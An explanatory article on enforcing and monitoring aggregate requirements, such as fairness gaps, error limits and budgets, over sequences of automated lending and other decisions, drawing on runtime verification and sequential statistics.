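# Enforcing requirements that hold over many decisions

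## What is a requirement over many decisions?

An aggregate requirement is a condition that is true or false of a collection or sequence of decisions, not of any single decision in it. For example, a regulator compares the rates at which a bank approves men and women over a year, a hospital limits the share of scans it misreads, and an advertiser sets a monthly budget. Software now makes or proposes many of these decisions, usually one at a time and without knowing which cases will come next. Enforcing an aggregate requirement therefore means changing individual decisions as the software makes them. Methods for doing this come from machine learning, statistics, economics and formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs behave as specified.

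Take a lender whose software accepts or rejects applicants in the order they apply. Every loan is for 10,000 euros, and every applicant belongs to one of two groups, A and B. The lender can check some rules on each application alone, such as "never lend to a minor", which only requires the date of birth. If every decision in a year follows that rule, the rule holds for the year. Suppose the lender also sets three limits for each month. The acceptance rates of the two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. At most 25% of decisions may be wrong, where a wrong decision is a loan to someone who defaults or a refusal of someone who would have repaid. The month's loans may total at most 450,000 euros.

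You can't tell from a single application whether the lender meets these limits. The lender can reject one applicant from group B, or even ten in a row, and still have equal acceptance rates if it accepts enough others from that group. Even the cap on lending, the simplest of the three limits, depends on earlier decisions, since the forty-sixth loan of the month breaks it only because the lender has already made forty-five.

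### Fairness measures as counts

Suppose that one month looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants seen | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants accepted | 30 | 14 |
| Seen, and would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Accepted, and would repay | 28 | 12 |

These eight numbers are enough for the three fairness measures that Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, write as functions of a few counters. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

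| accepted(A) / seen(A) − accepted(B) / seen(B) | = | 30/60 − 14/40 | = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15

The *disparate impact ratio* divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them, the lower by the higher:

0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

In the United States, a common test for this ratio is the "four-fifths rule", under which a value below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination (its legal standing is discussed later). Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or about 0.74, so the practice fails the test.

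The *equal opportunity gap* compares acceptance rates only among people who truly qualify, which here means those who would repay:

| 28/40 − 12/20 | = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

The month's decisions break a 10-point limit on the demographic parity gap but just meet the same limit on the equal opportunity gap. The ratio can also be low when the gap is small. A lender that accepts 5% of one group and 3.5% of the other has a gap of only 1.5 points, but its ratio is 0.70, the same as in the table.

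The lender met the other two limits, which can be checked from the same counts. It made 4 loans to people who default and refused 20 people who would have repaid, so 24 of its 100 decisions were wrong. It lent 440,000 euros.

If nobody from one group has appeared, that group's acceptance rate is zero divided by zero. *Fairness Shields* sets the gap to 0 by convention in this case, so a lender that has seen nobody from group B complies trivially. Computing the equal opportunity gap also requires knowing whether each applicant would repay, which *Fairness Shields* assumes is revealed after the decision. A real lender learns this late for the people it accepted and usually never learns it for those it refused.

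Counting also reduces computation. A hundred decisions to accept or reject can form 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, but the number of acceptances can take only 101 values. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction-Based Decision Making for Statistical Properties*, call a property statistical if a fixed set of counters and states is enough to track it. Their examples include limits on imbalance and budgets of at most N acceptances. The counts themselves are needed because the acceptance rate alone doesn't determine how later decisions will change it. If 1 is an acceptance and 0 a rejection, the sequences 10 and 1010 both have a rate of 1/2, but two more acceptances raise the first to 3/4 and the second to 2/3. A discounted sum weights each decision by when it was made, so it depends on the order of decisions, and no small set of counters can track it.

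### When the requirement applies, and who acts on it

The table covers one month because the lender chose to judge itself monthly. A requirement's *horizon* is the number of decisions, or the length of time, after which someone judges it, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of cases and decisions in one run of the system. Changing the horizon can reverse the verdict on the same trace. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, each country receives 10,000 doses a month. Under the second, one country receives 40,000 doses in the first two months and the other receives 40,000 in the last two. Both plans give the countries equal totals after four months, but two months into the second plan, one country has 40,000 doses and the other has none. The paper therefore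 distinguishes fairness at the end from fairness at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever a particular event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

For a requirement that applies at every step, the natural quantity is the *running average*, the average over all decisions so far. If x₁, x₂ and so on are 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the running average after t decisions is (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t. It varies widely at first (after one decision it is either 0 or 1), so any sensible bound on it needs a grace period. The value it approaches as decisions continue without end, if there is one, is the *limit average*. A breach of a bound on the running average can be detected as soon as it happens, but no finite record can settle a claim about the limit average. In formal verification, this is the distinction between safety and liveness properties.

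Two components can run alongside the lender's software. A *monitor* observes decisions and reports whether the requirement holds, without changing anything. An *enforcer*, which some papers call a shield, receives each proposed decision and may change it before it takes effect. Each such change is an *intervention*, and the designer assigns it an *intervention cost*. This cost can be the same for every change, or higher when the software was more confident in the original decision.

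With hindsight, it is easy to work out what an enforcer should have done in the month above. Accepting two more applicants from group B would have raised that group's rate to 16/40, or 40%, and closed the gap to exactly 10 points, but the resulting 46 loans would have exceeded the lender's cap. Refusing three people from group A whom the software had accepted would have narrowed the gap enough (27/60 is 45%) and stayed under the cap. So would accepting one more from B and refusing two from A. If each changed decision counts as 1, either repair totals 3. If changes are instead weighted by the software's confidence, three borderline cases at 0.2 each total 0.6. However, if all three people refused from group A would have repaid, the lender's wrong decisions would rise from 24 to 27, breaking its error limit. An enforcer has to make such choices during the month, before it is clear who else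 will apply.

### Why a fair decision-maker can produce an unfair batch

Software built to treat the groups alike can still violate the requirement by chance, at least over short horizons. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and a target range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the share of heads. The probability of exactly k heads in t tosses is C(t, k)/2ᵗ, where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of t. In a batch of 10 tosses, the share falls outside the range when there are 3 heads or fewer, or 7 or more. The probability of 3 or fewer is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1,024, and doubling it to include 7 or more gives about 34%. The probability of falling outside the range drops to about 3.5% in batches of 100 and to below one in a billion in batches of 1,000.

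The difference between two groups' acceptance rates fluctuates more than either rate alone, because both rates vary by chance. Suppose the lender's software accepts each applicant from either group with probability one half, independently of the others. With 60 applicants from A and 40 from B in a month, the standard deviation of the difference between the two acceptance rates is √(0.25/60 + 0.25/40), or about 10 percentage points. The lender therefore breaks its 10-point limit in roughly three months out of ten, even though it treats both groups the same. With a hundred times as many applicants, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point and the lender almost never breaks the limit. Software that makes no random choices is affected in the same way, because chance also determines who applies each month.

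Personnel researchers encountered the problem long before machine learning researchers did. In simulations by Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), reported in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, the four-fifths rule often gave a false alarm even though the underlying groups did not differ. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that the rule also fails to detect a large number of actual cases of discrimination.

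"Equal acceptance rates" can be a requirement on the decisions actually made or on the probabilities behind them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the two by modelling each decision as the toss of a coin that may have its own bias. One measure averages the outcomes of the tosses, and the other averages the biases. For independent decisions with a fixed probability, the two measures converge in the long run, but without independence they may not. For example, a lender could toss one fair coin at the start of each month and accept everybody from group A and nobody from group B that month if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Every applicant then has the same one-half chance of a loan, but the acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points in every month with applicants from both groups.

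Averaging over runs hides bad months in a similar way. Alamdari and colleagues score individual traces, then score a policy (a rule for choosing decisions) by the expected score of the traces it produces. A policy with no gap in nine months out of ten and a gap of 50 points in the tenth has an average gap of 5 points. That average is within a 10-point limit, but the policy breaks the limit every tenth month.

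The purpose of a requirement determines which of the two meanings is right. A cap on lending concerns only the money actually lent, so staying within budget in expectation is not enough. The right meaning is less clear for discrimination. A complaint about unequal treatment is arguably about the probabilities, and the realised rates are evidence of those probabilities, though noisy in a small batch. An enforcer of the kind described here usually works on the realised rates.

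### Design-time methods and runtime enforcement

Most methods for making automated decisions fair act before deployment. Developers can change the training data, for instance by reweighting examples from one group, or add a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They can also leave the trained model alone and adjust its output, typically by moving the score threshold above which the lender accepts applicants. All three methods shape the probabilities of future decisions, but none keeps a record of the decisions as they accumulate. If the first thirty applicants of the month happen to produce a wide gap between groups, the lender still applies the same threshold to the thirty-first.

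Besides chance, developers face error from estimating a model on limited data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that this error can move the realised trade-off between fairness and accuracy away from the one the designer intended, and that a small overall loss can hide a larger shift in which group bears the prediction errors. The population can also change after deployment, partly because of the lender's own earlier decisions.

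*Fairness Shields* reports experiments on classifiers trained on four public datasets (income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing) with five methods, four of which aim at fairness. The experiments simulated 30 runs for each configuration, with limits of 5 to 20 percentage points on the gap between groups. Without an enforcer, the classifiers broke the limit on demographic parity in 44% of cases (42% according to an appendix), over batches of 100 decisions, and the limit on equal opportunity in 65%, over batches of 75. With an enforcer, they never broke either limit.

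These percentages do not isolate the effect of chance, because some of the classifiers remained clearly biased after training. On the reoffending data, with gender as the group, the four fairness methods left demographic parity gaps of 12 to 17 points, too large to meet a 5-point limit reliably. The methods also did not improve every measure at once. On the income data, one of them cut the demographic parity gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 0.2, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 9.6 to 32.8. The experiments do show that training for fairness with these methods is a poor substitute for checking the batch.

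A runtime enforcer keeps running counts of past decisions, compares them with the limit and the decisions still to come, and overrides the software when the total is at risk of breaking the limit. It needs to know the applicant's group, the proposed decision and the penalty assigned to changing it, but not how the model works. For equal opportunity, it also needs to learn later who was actually qualified. The enforcer can reverse a decision outright, but *Algorithmic Fairness* also mentions gentler options, such as reversing it only with some small probability or lowering the threshold for one group. Moving a threshold can therefore be a design-time method or a runtime one, depending on whether anyone moves it again in response to what happens afterwards. Because the enforcer takes past decisions into account, two applicants from the same group with identical files can receive different answers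 depending on who applied before them.

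## Which of these requirements can be enforced one decision at a time?

The answer depends on the requirement and on what the enforcer may do to a decision. The most limited enforcer can only stop the system. Schneider studied this kind of enforcer in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for computer security, where firewalls and operating systems watch a program's steps and stop it if the next one would break a rule. One such rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The enforcer only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and stop it if it then tries to send a message.

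Schneider proved that halting can enforce only safety properties. The argument starts from what such an enforcer can observe. It sees a single run, so the rule has to be a condition on each run by itself. It has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will make up for it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it at all. Together these conditions give the definition of a safety property P:

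If a trace σ violates P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ violates P.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies P. "Every user who asks for a resource eventually gets it" is a liveness property, because someone who has waited a year might still get access tomorrow. "Nobody waits longer than 30 seconds" is a safety property, because once someone has waited longer than that, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Adding a deadline therefore turns this liveness property into a safety property. But Schneider notes that some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the system. The 30-second limit is one example, because the user keeps waiting after the system stops.

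Halting can enforce the lender's cap on monthly lending, which is a safety property. After 45 loans of 10,000 euros the enforcer stops all lending until the next month, and no sequence of applicants can push the total higher. But halting can't repair a gap between acceptance rates. Suppose that just before the last decision of the month the lender has accepted 30 of 60 applicants from group A and 14 of 39 from group B, a gap of 14 points. If the enforcer stops the software, both rates stay where they are. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the first two decisions of a month may well be an acceptance from A and a refusal from B. That is a gap of 100 points, and an enforcer that halted on it would stop all lending on the first day.

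### Delaying and flipping decisions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed stronger enforcers, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change a run that already satisfies the rule.

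An edit automaton can achieve both by delaying actions. It holds each action back while signalling to the program that the action has gone through, then releases everything it has held once the sequence is valid. Databases do much the same with transactions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this works for any "renewal property", provided the empty run counts as valid and a computer can decide whether a finite run is valid. A renewal property is one where an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

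The enforcer could keep the lender within its 10-point limit by delaying answers. Suppose the software accepts someone from A, refuses someone from B, accepts another person from B and refuses another from A. The enforcer releases the first answer immediately, because the gap counts as 0 while nobody from B has applied. It holds back the next two, which would bring the gap to 100 points and then 50. After the fourth, both acceptance rates are one half, so it releases the last three answers unchanged. If the software consistently favours A, though, the held answers may never go out.

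Delay also works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that an enforcer can't let a program send an email, read the reply, and then decide that the program never sent it. They add that delaying some actions changes their effect, and that an enforcer may be unable to insert others, for instance because it lacks a secret key. Many decisions covered by aggregate requirements can't wait either. An advertisement has to appear while the page loads, and a lender that takes a month to answer an applicant in effect refuses the loan for that month.

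The remaining option is a restricted form of editing, in which the enforcer suppresses the proposed answer and immediately inserts the opposite one for the same applicant. Flipping decisions this way can repair a rate, but it gives up transparency, because for most of the month later applicants might still close the gap without any help. To avoid changing any month that would have turned out fine, an enforcer would have to wait until failure was certain, and by then it might have one decision left to change when it needed three. An enforcer of rates will therefore sometimes change decisions that turn out not to have needed it, so the methods for meeting deadlines, described later, aim to keep the expected amount of intervention low instead of aiming for perfect transparency.

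### Deadlines, running averages and limits

For the requirements met so far, the classification looks like this:

| Requirement | Type | What an enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lend at most 450,000 euros this month | Safety | The power to refuse or halt |
| Keep the gap within 10 points at month's end | Safety, but repairable until the deadline | The power to flip, used early enough |
| Keep the acceptance rate between 40% and 60% after a grace period | Safety | The power to flip in both directions |
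| Bring the acceptance rate to 50% in the long run | Liveness | The power to flip, for as long as decisions continue |
| Make at most 25% wrong decisions this month | Safety | Assumptions about who will repay |

The last row differs from the others because the enforcer doesn't control the outcome. It can accept or refuse an applicant, but either answer may turn out to be wrong, so no enforcer can guarantee the error limit in every possible month.

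A limit on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates is easier to enforce. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out, an enforcer that can flip decisions can always meet it at a fixed deadline, whatever the threshold and whoever applies, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone makes the gap zero. These extremes are undesirable, but an unusual order of applicants can force the enforcer close to one. Suppose the first 99 applicants are from A, the software accepts about half of them, and the hundredth is the only one from B. B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 100%, so the gap will be about 50 points whatever the enforcer decides. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, it must have accepted at most 9 of the 99, or at least 90. An enforcer that has to succeed in every run must therefore push A's rate towards 0 or 100% if the deadline approaches and nobody from B has applied.

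Running averages become harder to move as decisions accumulate. If xₜ is again 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and μₜ is the running average, then

μₜ − μₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − μₜ₋₁)/t

and since both xₜ and μₜ₋₁ lie between 0 and 1, one decision can move the average by at most 1/t. Cano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use this to show that an enforcer can hold an average without any information about the process that proposes the decisions. It accepts whenever the average so far is at or below some target p, and rejects otherwise. The average then never strays more than 1/t from p. For p = 50% the rule alternates between accepting and rejecting, without regard to the applicants, so it proves only that enforcement is possible. A less intrusive enforcer would wait until the average was about to leave its range. In an example from Cano and colleagues, in *Energy Shields for Fairness*,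 40 of 100 decisions have been acceptances and the lower bound is 40%. One more rejection would make the rate 40/101, or 39.6%, so the enforcer turns it into an acceptance.

A limit average is a liveness property, because no finite series of initial decisions determines it. If a lender rejects its first 1,000 applicants and then alternates between acceptance and rejection forever, its acceptance rate reaches 40% after 5,000 decisions and 49% after 50,000. The rate approaches 50%, the same limit it would have without the initial rejections.

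A monitor can't predict the limit without assumptions about the process. Cano and colleagues show this with a counterexample in *Algorithmic Fairness*. One process tosses a coin that always lands tails. Another uses the same coin for the first k tosses, then switches to a coin that always lands heads. The share of heads approaches 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, but the first k tosses are identical. If k is a million, a monitor that has seen a million tails has no evidence favoring either process, and nine million tosses later the share of heads could be 90%. Since k can be any number, more data doesn't help, and the only interval sure to contain the limit is the whole range from 0 to 1. Prediction would be possible if, for instance, the monitor could assume that the same coin is used throughout.

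An enforcer can guarantee a limit that no monitor could predict, because it determines the outcomes itself. The alternating rule brings the average to 50% even if the software behind it switches from rejecting everyone to accepting everyone at an unknown time. The guarantee covers only the outcomes the enforcer determines, not who applies or who repays.

### Recent work on enforcing liveness

Until recently, most work on enforcers for learned systems dealt only with safety. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that also handles liveness, for systems such as warehouse robots, which must never drop a parcel (safety) but must eventually deliver it (liveness). The robot's software assigns a probability to each possible action, and the enforcer sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It also counts how many times in a row the robot has passed up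 an action that would make progress, and raises that action's probability as the count grows.

For example, suppose a robot at a junction turns towards the delivery point with probability 0.02, and the enforcement strength is 0.1 per missed chance. After five misses, the enforcer adds 0.5 to that action's weight and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.52/1.5, or about 35%. The enforcer also drops any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, so after enough misses the robot is certain to take the turn, and the count then starts again.

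The proof that the robot will always eventually make progress requires a finite model of the possible states and moves, though not of their probabilities. Anand and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, whose movements are too complex for such a model. They approximated the movements with a crude 60-by-60 grid, so the guarantee no longer applied. With their method, the lander came down on its pad in 87% of 200 simulated landings, compared with 31% with an enforcer that covered only safety and 10.5% with no enforcer.

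These results concern things that must happen eventually, or again and again, which is a weaker requirement than a rate. Anand and colleagues show that their enforcer can guarantee a minimum frequency, but only up to one divided by the number of states in the model. With 100 states that is 1%, far too low for an acceptance target. *Energy Shields for Fairness* presents an enforcer that controls the average directly, flipping decisions with a probability that grows as the running average moves away from the target (a later section gives the details). The enforcer keeps the average within a tolerated range with high probability and brings it to the target in the limit, though the guarantees weaken if the software's own acceptance probability changes over time.

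### Requirements on all possible runs

Some requirements concern more than the run in progress. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, compare two promises that a service provider might make. One is that the mean response time in each run is below 1 second, and the other is that the mean over all runs is below 1 second. Suppose a system has 100 possible runs with the same number of requests each. The mean response time is 0.5 seconds in 99 of them and 20 seconds in the other. The mean over all runs is (99 × 0.5 + 20)/100, or about 0.7 seconds, so the system keeps the promise about all runs, but the slow run breaks the promise about each run.

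The promise about each execution is a property, meaning a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. The promise about all executions is a hyperproperty, Clarkson and Schneider's term for a set of acceptable *sets* of traces. Nobody can check it from one run, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. "Every applicant has the same chance of a loan" is also a hyperproperty, because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. The lender that tosses a coin each month in the earlier example meets this requirement, although any single month looks like blatant discrimination.

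An enforcer sees one run at a time, so it can't enforce a hyperproperty directly, but it can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that implies it. If the mean is below 1 second in every run, it is also below 1 second over all runs, but this rule forbids the rare slow run that would have done no harm. Removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks an ordinary property, as Clarkson and Schneider point out, but it can break a hyperproperty, so an enforcer's interventions can cause a violation. If an enforcer ruled out 70 of the 99 fast runs above, the mean over the remaining 30 runs would rise to 1.15 seconds.

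### Writing a rate as a formula

To build an enforcer or monitor automatically, engineers have to write the requirement in a formal language. The standard choice is linear temporal logic. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) defines its formulas as true-or-false statements combined with "not", "and", "next" and "until". These operators can be used to define "always" and "eventually", so the logic can express "every refusal is eventually followed by a review", but it has no operator for counting.

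In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note that the version of temporal logic that looks back over past events can't add up numbers. It therefore can't directly express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. One workaround is to encode the window in true-or-false statements. "At most one false alarm in the last four decisions" becomes a ban on each of the six pairs of positions where two false alarms could occur. But for at most five false alarms in the last hundred decisions, the list would have to ban more than a billion combinations of six positions. More compact encodings exist for a fixed window, but none exist for an average over the whole run, because its counts grow without limit. Kekatos and colleagues recommend languages that support arithmetic, either a richer temporal logic with sums and counts or a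 language for computing on streams of data.

### Requirements that no sequence can meet

Sometimes no set of decisions can meet the requirement. Suppose an employer wants to accept 60 to 70% of the candidates from each group, and four candidates from one group apply. The employer can accept only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them, and none of these rates is within the target range. *Fairness Shields* (Cano et al.) gives a similar case with two candidates and a target of 20 to 40%.

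With n candidates, the possible rates are 1/n apart, so a target range from l to u always contains one of them if n is at least 1/(u − l). For a 10-point range, that is 10 candidates. Some smaller groups can also meet the 60 to 70% target (two out of three is 67%, for example), and only groups of one, two, four and seven cannot. One of the methods in *Fairness Shields* waives its requirement in any period when either group is smaller than 1/(u − l). This keeps the guarantee accurate but leaves small groups without protection.

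Requirements can also conflict with each other. Schneider observed that several halting enforcers can run together and the program will obey all their rules. Enforcers that flip decisions can conflict, because an extra acceptance that narrows the gap between groups may exceed the lending cap. Accepting everyone or refusing everyone always produces a gap of zero, but in the month described earlier either choice would break the lender's limit of 25 wrong decisions. Accepting all 100 applicants would produce 40 wrong decisions, and refusing them all would produce 60.

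Fairness measures conflict in a more systematic way when groups have different base rates, that is, different shares of people who truly qualify. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this for risk scores. A score can't in general mean the same thing in both groups and also be equally high, on average, for the qualified people in each group and for the unqualified people in each group. The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions, which follows from a short identity. Let p be a group's base rate, T the share of qualified people who are accepted, F the share of unqualified people who are accepted, and V the share of accepted people who are qualified. Then

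F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

If p differs between two groups, then T, F and V can't all be the same in both, unless nobody unqualified gets through.

In the lender's month, 40 of the 60 applicants from A would repay, and 20 of the 40 from B. Suppose the lender accepts 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default, in both groups. It makes 35 loans in A, and borrowers repay 30 of them (86%). It makes 20 loans in B, and borrowers repay 15 of them (75%). To bring A's repayment rate down to 75% without refusing more applicants who would repay, the lender would have to accept 5 more applicants from A who would default. Defaulters from A would then have a 50% chance of getting a loan, compared with 25% for defaulters from B.

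Equal acceptance rates lead to a similar conflict. A group's acceptance rate is pT + (1 − p)F, so if T and F are the same in both groups, the gap between them is

(p_A − p_B) × (T − F) = (2/3 − 1/2) × (0.75 − 0.25) ≈ 0.083

This is within the lender's 10-point limit. The theorems concern exact equality, so they don't rule out meeting all the requirements when some gap is allowed. How small the limit can be depends on the other requirements. With these decisions the lender makes exactly 25 mistakes, the most it allows itself. If it lowered the limit to 5 points while keeping T and F equal across groups, T − F could be at most 0.3. It would then make at least 28 mistakes, by accepting everyone who would repay and 70% of those who would default. Even an enforcer that knew who would repay could not meet all of these requirements in that month.

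## How can a running system measure whether it complies?

A system can measure compliance for past decisions by counting them. If a lender has accepted 14 of 40 applicants from group B and accepts the next one, its acceptance rate for that group rises from 35% to 15/41, or 36.6%. Cano and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that this count is exact whatever process produces the decisions. A monitor can therefore check the monthly lending cap and the 10-point limit on realised acceptance rates without statistical inference.

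To judge whether the software gives both groups the same chance of a loan, or to predict next month's gap between them, a monitor has to estimate the probabilities behind the decisions, because counting past decisions doesn't reveal them. It reports the estimate as an interval, with an upper limit on the probability that the true value lies outside it.

### Checking once and checking all the time

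Suppose that the software accepts each applicant independently, with the same unknown probability. Cano and colleagues give two intervals of the form μₜ ± ε, where μₜ is the running average after t decisions, δ is the permitted probability of error and the logarithms are natural:

Pointwise: ε = √( log(2/δ) / (2t) )

Uniform: ε = √( 1.1 × (2 log(π log(t)/√6) + log(2/δ)) / t )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), they give:

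| Decisions so far | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.282 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.094 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.031 |

The pointwise interval suits a lender that checks once, on a date fixed in advance. It has at least a 95% chance of containing the true acceptance probability on that date. The uniform interval suits a monitor that checks after every decision, because there is at least a 95% chance that it contains the true value at all of the checks, however long the monitor runs.

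With pointwise intervals, each check adds another chance of error. A lender that tests each month's decisions separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it pools each month's decisions with all the earlier ones, false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly, because the checks share data. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that even for a fair coin, the pointwise interval will miss the true value at some time with probability 1. The interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but the largest swings of the average shrink a little more slowly, so one eventually exceeds it.

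For a 95% interval, that argument applies only after about 10¹⁷ tosses. The problem appears much sooner with less cautious intervals, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They drew 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations and repeatedly recomputed a standard lower bound on the average, which has a 10% error rate when computed only once. The share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

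One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the checks, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The intervals then stop narrowing, because halving the permitted error at each check offsets the gain from new data. The uniform formula above instead divides the error among blocks of time, each longer than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is two, the first million decisions need only about 20 blocks.

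A gap between groups is harder to estimate than a single rate. Henzinger and colleagues estimate the gap directly, rather than computing an interval for each group and combining the two. They pair the first applicant from A with the first from B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1, and the average difference estimates the gap. With 1,000 pairs, the pointwise interval is ±8.6 points, compared with ±9.4 from combining two separate intervals. The lender's month provides only 40 pairs, which gives ±43 points. The 15-point gap is exact for that month's decisions, but it is very weak evidence about whether the software favours group A. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 3,000 pairs, or more than six years at this rate.

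### When the process changes

Both formulas can be badly wrong if decisions aren't independent. Cano and colleagues describe a process with two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The process keeps tossing one coin and switches to the other with a small probability at each step, say 1 in 10,000. In the long run it uses each coin half the time, so the share of heads approaches 50%. But there is a 90% chance that it uses only one coin for the first 1,000 tosses. If that coin favours heads, the monitor will typically report with 95% confidence that the long-run share is between 86% and 94%. The uniform interval, which runs from about 81% to 99%, also excludes 50%.

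This is the earlier problem of predicting a limit average, because the same 1,000 tosses could have come from a process that never switches. Some processes have no long-run rate. If a system alternates between blocks of acceptances and blocks of refusals, each block twice as long as the last, its running acceptance rate swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

If the monitor can see which coin is in use, it can keep separate counts for each. Henzinger and colleagues do this for Markov chains, processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A lending process might move from a state representing an applicant's group and credit score to "accepted" or "refused", and then to the next applicant. Each visit to a state is another toss of the same coin. In the run 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the three visits to state 1 lead to states 2, 1 and 2, so the record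 for "from 1 to 2" is 1, 0, 1. The earlier formulas apply to this record, with the number of visits in place of t. The method assumes that the probabilities stay fixed and that the process keeps returning to every state.

Often the monitor sees only part of the state, for example the applicant's group but not the credit score. Henzinger and colleagues then need an upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. They also assume that the process has already settled into its long-run behaviour. For a simple rate, the pointwise interval becomes

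ε = √( 9 × τ × log(2/δ) / (2t) )

where τ is the bound on the mixing time. If τ is 100, the interval is 30 times as wide as for independent decisions, and reaching ±0.043 takes 900,000 decisions instead of 1,000.

They tested this monitor on a simulated lender with 171 hidden states. Each update took under 50 microseconds on average. Their bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps, and after some 700 million steps the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1, although the estimate had nearly settled. They calculated that an interval of ±0.1 for the demographic parity gap would take about a trillion observations, which is more than 30 years at 1,000 decisions a second. A simpler measure, the share of all cases that are accepted applicants from A minus the same share for B, would take 4 billion observations. The demographic parity gap needs more because it divides one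 uncertain quantity by another, which magnifies the errors. The guarantee is correct, but a lender could use it only with a much tighter bound on the mixing time.

Decisions can also change the population. A bank might offer loans at equal rates to the eligible members of two groups, but more borrowers from the poorer group might default, which lowers their credit scores. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built a monitor for the resulting gap in average credit scores. It requires a known rule for how each event shifts the average. For example, if a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point, one repayment in a group of 10 people raises the group's average by 0.1.

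Suppose three borrowers from that group have scores of 6, 4 and 5, and all repay. The monitor subtracts the change accumulated before each observation (0, 0.1 and 0.2), which leaves 6, 3.9 and 4.8. Their average, 4.9, estimates the group's starting level, and adding the total change of 0.3 gives a current estimate of 5.2. In simulations of lending and of inspectors choosing which sites to visit, the monitor produced tight estimates with little computation. It assumes that each repayment or default happens in the same step as the loan, though the paper acknowledges that in practice it may come later.

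### Betting against compliance

Instead of estimating a rate, a monitor may only need to raise an alarm when there is strong evidence that the lender is breaking its limit. One way to do this is to bet against the claim that the lender complies.

The monitor can test the claim that each decision has at most a 25% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before, by betting against it. It starts with an imaginary 1 euro. Each wrong decision multiplies its money by 1.6, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 25%, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the monitor loses money on average. It raises an alarm if its money ever reaches 20 euros.

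The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler could stop on reaching 20 euros and leave with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 euro on average, which is impossible when no bet is favourable. By the general result, Ville's inequality, an alarm at 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, however often the monitor checks the total. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an *e-process*. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) formally defines an e-process as one whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim is true. The paper uses e-processes for audits in which the auditor chooses each new case using earlier results and can stop at any time.

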